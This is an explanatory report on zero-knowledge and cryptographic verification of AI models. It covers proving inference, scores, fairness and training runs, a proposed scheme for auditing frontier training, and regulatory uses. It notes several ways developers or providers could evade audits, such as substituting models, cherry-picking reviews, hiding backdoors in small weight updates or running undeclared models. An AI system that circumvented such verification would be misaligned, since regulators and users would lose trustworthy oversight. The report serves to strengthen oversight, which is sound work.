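The developer has to commit to its model before it sees the questions, because otherwise it could train the model on them. The questions also have to be unpublished, since the developer could have trained on published ones before committing. Each question works only once, because the developer has to read it to answer it and prove the answer. This is a problem for tests that contain sensitive or classified material. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions work on audits in which the developer never sees the questions and the auditor never sees the model, but the provers described so far can't process inputs they can't read.

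Proofs matter during the test as well as afterwards. Without them, the developer could send the evaluator's questions to a more careful model or have its staff correct the replies. Proofs are also practical at this stage. A thousand questions of 1,000 tokens each, including the replies, come to a million tokens, which FlashProve can prove in about two and a half hours on one GPU. Checking the proofs takes nearly five hours on a 24-thread CPU. FlashProve can't prove tests in which a model works on a long task with tools, because they far exceed its limit of 1,024 tokens. Evaluators also sometimes fine-tune a model to find out what it could do without its safeguards. The fine-tuned model has different weights, so the commitment to the original weights doesn't cover it.

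In the third step, the evaluator has to publish the commitment. If the evaluator reports only the name "Model X", the developer can later decide which weights that name refers to. Hospital staff won't compare long strings by eye, so their software has to check each proof against the regulator's list. If a hospital buys access through a reseller, the reseller has to pass on the proofs and the exact input. If the reseller adds its own instructions, they become part of the input, and the hospital can verify the reply only if it can see them.

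Every month, the regulator could run the random check described earlier on 459 deployed replies. FlashProve would take a little over an hour to prove them if the requests fit its limit.

Updates are harder to handle because changing a single weight produces an unrelated commitment, which doesn't reveal whether the developer made a tiny correction or replaced the whole model. If every change requires a full evaluation, developers will either put off useful fixes or serve untested models. The developer could prove that no weight changed by more than a small amount, but small changes can still introduce a backdoor. The regulator therefore has to decide which tests each kind of change requires, and the proofs can only show whether the provider followed those rules.

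If an evaluator finds a dangerous flaw in a model and the regulator withdraws its approval, proofs made against the model's old commitment still pass the cryptographic check. The hospital's software therefore has to look up the current list each time, as web browsers do for certificates that their issuers have withdrawn.

### Proving a score

In this audit, the evaluator sees the replies and marks them. A developer can instead run the test itself and publish the score with a proof that the committed weights get that many answers right on a given test set. To do this, the developer proves each prediction, compares it with the answer key and adds up the matches.

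Researchers proved such scores well before they could prove a language model's computation. Jiaheng Zhang and colleagues proved the accuracy of decision trees in 2020, and zkCNN did the same for image networks a year later. In 2022, Daniel Kang and colleagues published the first proof for a network that classifies full-size images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The network's top five guesses included the correct label 79% of the time. Kang's group also designed a protocol that lets a customer learn a hidden model's accuracy on the customer's own test set.

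South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, combine many proofs of single outputs into one attestation that a model with fixed private weights reached a given score on public inputs. Without such an attestation, readers have to trust developers' published benchmark results. The method accepts any network in a common exchange format, and they demonstrated it on image networks, recurrent networks and small transformers. The largest had about 250,000 weights, so the work shows the form of an attestation better than it shows the resources one would require for a modern language model.

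The same approach works for fairness. Suppose a bank's committed model approves 620 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 540 of 1,000 from another, and the rule allows a gap of at most 10 percentage points. The prover proves the 2,000 decisions and the two totals. To avoid division, it then shows that

|620 × 1,000 − 540 × 1,000| = 80,000 ≤ 100,000.

The proof covers only these 2,000 applicants. If the bank picked them, it could have picked a group with a small gap, so the auditor should choose them or draw them at random from an applicant list the bank committed to earlier.

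Researchers have also proved fairness properties of training and of individual decisions. In 2023, Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues proved that a decision tree came from a training procedure that enforces a fairness rule. In 2024, Chhavi Yadav and colleagues published FairProof, which gives each customer a certificate about their own decision. The certificate proves that the decision would stay the same if a sensitive attribute such as sex took any value and the customer's other data changed by less than a stated distance. A bank could issue these certificates without choosing a test group. However, FairProof handles small, fully connected networks. A model can also treat customers with similar data consistently and still approve one group far less often than another.

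### Proving how a model was trained

A test score gives no information about where the weights came from. A rights holder may want to know whether a developer trained on certain books, and a regulator may want to know how much computing power the training took. For such questions, the statement has to cover the training itself:

*There are data D matching the commitment C<sub>D</sub> and starting weights W₀ matching C₀ such that the declared training procedure, applied update by update, turns W₀ into weights matching C.*

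Each training update computes a prediction, a slope and a new weight. Take a model with a single weight of 2. For the input 3, it predicts 6, and the right answer is 7. The slope of the squared error with respect to the weight is 2 × (6 − 7) × 3 = −6. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 2 − 0.05 × (−6) = 2.3, which gives a better prediction of 6.9. The proof has to cover all three steps, including any rounding, and then start the next update from 2.3. It must also fix the order of the data and all random choices, since a trainer who can choose them freely can steer the result.

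A large model needs many thousands of updates, and each one takes more work than an inference. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) collects the costs that earlier systems reported, and the table adds VeriLoRA, a prover for a kind of fine-tuning that trains only small additions to the original weights:

| System | Model | Weights | Proving time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | logistic regression | about 1,000 | 10 minutes, after an hour of commitments | a training run |
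| Confidential-DPproof | logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours | a training run with a privacy guarantee |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | 328 s | one update |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | 10.1 million | 882 s | one update |
| VeriLoRA | OPT-13B | 13 billion | about 250 s | one update of the small additions |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 10,000 updates would take 102 days. ZKAudit, by Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, can prove that training took place and also answer an auditor's questions about the data and weights. Once the developer has committed to both, the auditor can ask for the result of any agreed calculation on them, such as how many of a publisher's images are in the data, and receive it with a proof.

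*zkLLMPoT* proves how well a trained model performs on text the auditor chooses. Although its full title refers to a proof of training, it leaves training out of the proof to avoid the computation that would require. The auditor first decides how to measure the model and which results are acceptable. The trainer then fixes the circuit and commits to the weights, and the auditor reveals the test text only after that. The trainer runs the model, commits to the result and to the activations between layers, and proves the result layer by layer with sumchecks and lookups. The auditor accepts if the proof passes and the result is in the agreed range.

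By default, the measure is the model's average error in predicting the next token. In published results quoted in the paper, extra training on biomedical text reduced the error on such text from 1.32 to 0.99 (a drop in perplexity from about 3.7 to 2.7), while the error on the original kind of text rose from 1.19 to 1.63. An auditor could therefore accept an error below 1.1 on biomedical text as evidence of biomedical training. But the trainer could also have reached that figure with different data or by copying someone else's model.

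Other measures require only a new final step in the circuit. The difference between the model's errors on two groups' texts gives a fairness check. An unusually low error on a single passage suggests that the model memorized it, which is evidence, though not proof, that the passage was in the training data.

For four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, *zkLLMPoT* reports that a proof for 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds to generate and less than half a second to check, and is 17 to 20 MiB in size. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds, once per model. A model with 13 billion weights takes 131 seconds to prove. Per weight and token, that is 26 to 41 times as long as Sable needs, although *zkLLMPoT* is designed to hide the weights and ran on an older GPU. The *zkLLMPoT* times are also sums of separate measurements of the main operations on made-up inputs of the right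 size, with some non-linear operations estimated from measurements at other sizes, rather than timings of complete proofs.

### A proposal for frontier training runs

None of these systems could follow the training of a leading model. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), propose a design that could, though nobody has built it yet. It proves randomly chosen pieces of the training run and uses outside evidence to prevent the trainer from inventing the rest:

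1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that commits it to the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the architecture.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six tensors in every layer at every update, and the trainer publishes the results as a chain.
3. A device that the auditor owns hashes the data passing between servers. Without it, the trainer could publish a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never took place.
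4. The auditor picks an update at random. The trainer reruns it from stored weights and proves that the values match the published hashes and that randomly chosen entries of the matrix products are correct.

The last proof runs in a virtual machine whose execution can be proved. The machine has special support for the 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point formats that GPUs use, so the proof checks the actual computation rather than an integer version of it. Each sampled entry is one row times one column, so the prover doesn't have to prove a whole matrix product. Like other sampling methods, this one would probably miss a trainer who altered only a few values or added forbidden data in only a few updates.

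Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want regulators to use the design to enforce thresholds on training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Training Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

They estimate that the design would add 2 to 10% to the cost of a $100 million run of that size. Most of the increase comes from making the GPUs give identical results every time, which slowed a model with 7 billion weights by 1.6 to 8.2% on eight GPUs. Storing the weights after each of the last 100 updates would take 81 TB, a modest amount for such a cluster. The estimate excludes proof generation, so it isn't comparable with the earlier figure they cite, an overhead of about 500,000 times for proving training. It also assumes a simple way of dividing the work. When the GPUs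 inside a server share each matrix product, current settings for exact repeatability reduce the bandwidth between them by 64 to 89%, and the program proposed to fix this does not exist yet.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning after the main training run, or training spread over several data centers, all of which are common in frontier AI development. FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models, so it could not prove the replies of any model trained under the first version of this scheme.

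### Is the model close to the best possible?

A trainer can follow its declared procedure exactly and still produce a poor model. An auditor can use a test score to estimate how often the model is wrong, but not to determine whether another model of the same kind would be wrong much less often. Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff studied how a prover could help the auditor determine this in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021).

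They fix a class of models H and an unknown population of labelled examples. Let L(h) be the probability that a model h is wrong on a random example, and let L<sub>min</sub> be the lowest such probability in H. The verifier sets a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The protocol has to meet two conditions:

- With an honest prover, the verifier ends up with a model that satisfies L(h) ≤ L<sub>min</sub> + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
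- Whatever a dishonest prover does, the verifier accepts a model that violates this bound with probability at most δ.

About 2,000 examples are enough to estimate L(h) to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence. L<sub>min</sub> is harder to estimate, because the verifier would have to rule out every better model in the class. The prover can help by pointing to evidence that no model in the class does well.

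Suppose a bank approves everyone whose credit score is at or above some cutoff, and H contains every possible cutoff. The bank claims that 600 is a good choice, that 10% of all applicants score below 600 but would repay, and that another 10% score 600 or more but would default. A cutoff of 600 is wrong about both groups, so its error is 20%. Any higher cutoff still rejects the first group, and any lower one still accepts the second, so every cutoff has an error of at least 10%. The verifier can check the two percentages on a small sample of its own, without trying any other cutoffs.

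This evidence shows only that 600 has at most twice the lowest possible error. For such cases, the paper loosens the definition to allow an accepted model's error to be up to a fixed multiple of L<sub>min</sub>, plus ε.

Goldwasser and colleagues combined *d* cutoff problems like this one. Learning good cutoffs for all of them takes a number of examples proportional to *d*, while verifying them takes roughly the square root of *d*. For 10,000 problems, the verifier needs roughly 100 times fewer examples than the learner, ignoring constants and logarithms. In 2023, Saachi Mutreja and Shafer showed that verification for classes of this complexity always takes at least about the square root of *d* examples, so the verifier needs more data as the class gets richer.

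The verifier can also use data that is easier to obtain than the prover's. For functions built from a few simple parity patterns, the prover needs labels for inputs it chooses, while the verifier can check the result with random examples. But for another class that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed, verifying takes nearly as many examples as learning.

No known protocol can prove that a large neural network performs nearly as well as the best model in its class. Where such protocols exist, the verifier needs its own examples from the relevant population. The guarantee compares a model only with others in its class, so even the best credit-score cutoff might be a bad way to decide on loans.

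### What companies and regulators could use them for

Infobae lists four uses that Anthropic names for FlashProve. The first is the evaluator's problem in the audit above. The second is detecting a compromised server, which may be the easiest to put into practice. The company that owns the model checks its own servers, so it already trusts the commitment and needs no registry. An attacker who alters replies must either send them without valid proofs or stay within what the proof allows. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that developers have their own reason to want this check, because it also guards against insiders.

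The third use is to prove that a particular model carried out a security review. Mint's *What is FlashProve?* gives the example of a software company proving that an advanced cybersecurity model examined its code. A proof could confirm that the model produced the review from the code in its input. However, the company could submit the code 20 times with slightly different instructions and publish the mildest review. A customer who wants to rely on the result should set the instructions itself.

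The fourth is to help regulators who require providers to serve only approved models. According to PYMNTS, Anthropic also sees proofs as part of a toolkit for checking compliance with AI pacing requirements. If a company had to account for all its chips by proving that they were serving approved models, it would have none left for secret training. At FlashProve's overhead, though, the proofs would take up nearly all the chips' time, so in practice a regulator could ask for only a small sample of proofs.

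These proofs require the provider's cooperation, because only someone who holds the weights can prove that the model produced a given reply. An auditor can send test questions to any public service without permission, but it cannot produce proofs for a closed model. A law could require cooperation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that nuclear non-proliferation inspectors can presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, and the same rule could apply to providers that refuse to supply proofs.

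A provider could prove every reply it is asked about and still run an unapproved model elsewhere. This problem is worst for models that a company uses only internally, because they have no customers to ask for proofs. MIRI suggests that an agreement should require approval for internal use too, but a regulator could not enforce that requirement by checking customers' replies.

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of international agreements along the same line. States first have to confirm that each declared use of AI chips is what its owner says it is, and that the declared models have the required properties. They then have to confirm that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centers. Proofs of inference and training could help with the declared uses. For the undeclared ones, states need other evidence, such as power measurements, satellite images or reports from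 staff.

The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Cryptographic proof is not a layer of its own. According to the paper, the chip features and monitoring devices could probably be circumvented until much more research is done, while whistleblower programs could start with little preparation. The paper covers projects that use thousands of chips for months, a scale at which the extra computation needed for proofs is hardest to provide.

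In MIRI's design for checking AI computation between parties with little trust in each other, zero-knowledge proofs are a "tentative plan B", to be used if they mature and become the better choice. The design's evidence would link each model run to the hardware that performed it and the time it ran, which a proof of inference cannot do. As with deployed replies, the checks would cover random samples of records that the operator had already committed to.

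The researchers at the AViD workshop, which FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May 2026, were more hopeful about the narrower task of proving which version of a model is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* calls this technically tractable with current methods and commercially useful. It also says that real-time proofs for the largest models are increasingly plausible in the coming years, but that many of the methods discussed at the workshop are not ready for use at scale.

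As of early November 2026, no major AI provider is known to attach such proofs to its models' replies. According to Ticong, Anthropic has not announced any integration of FlashProve into its commercial services, and FlashProve is labeled in its code repository as an unmaintained research artifact. Attestable's business is proofs of inference, but it has not published its code. No regulator appears to use such proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that the EU's threshold for training compute relies on developers' own reports, as did the US threshold until its repeal in 2025.
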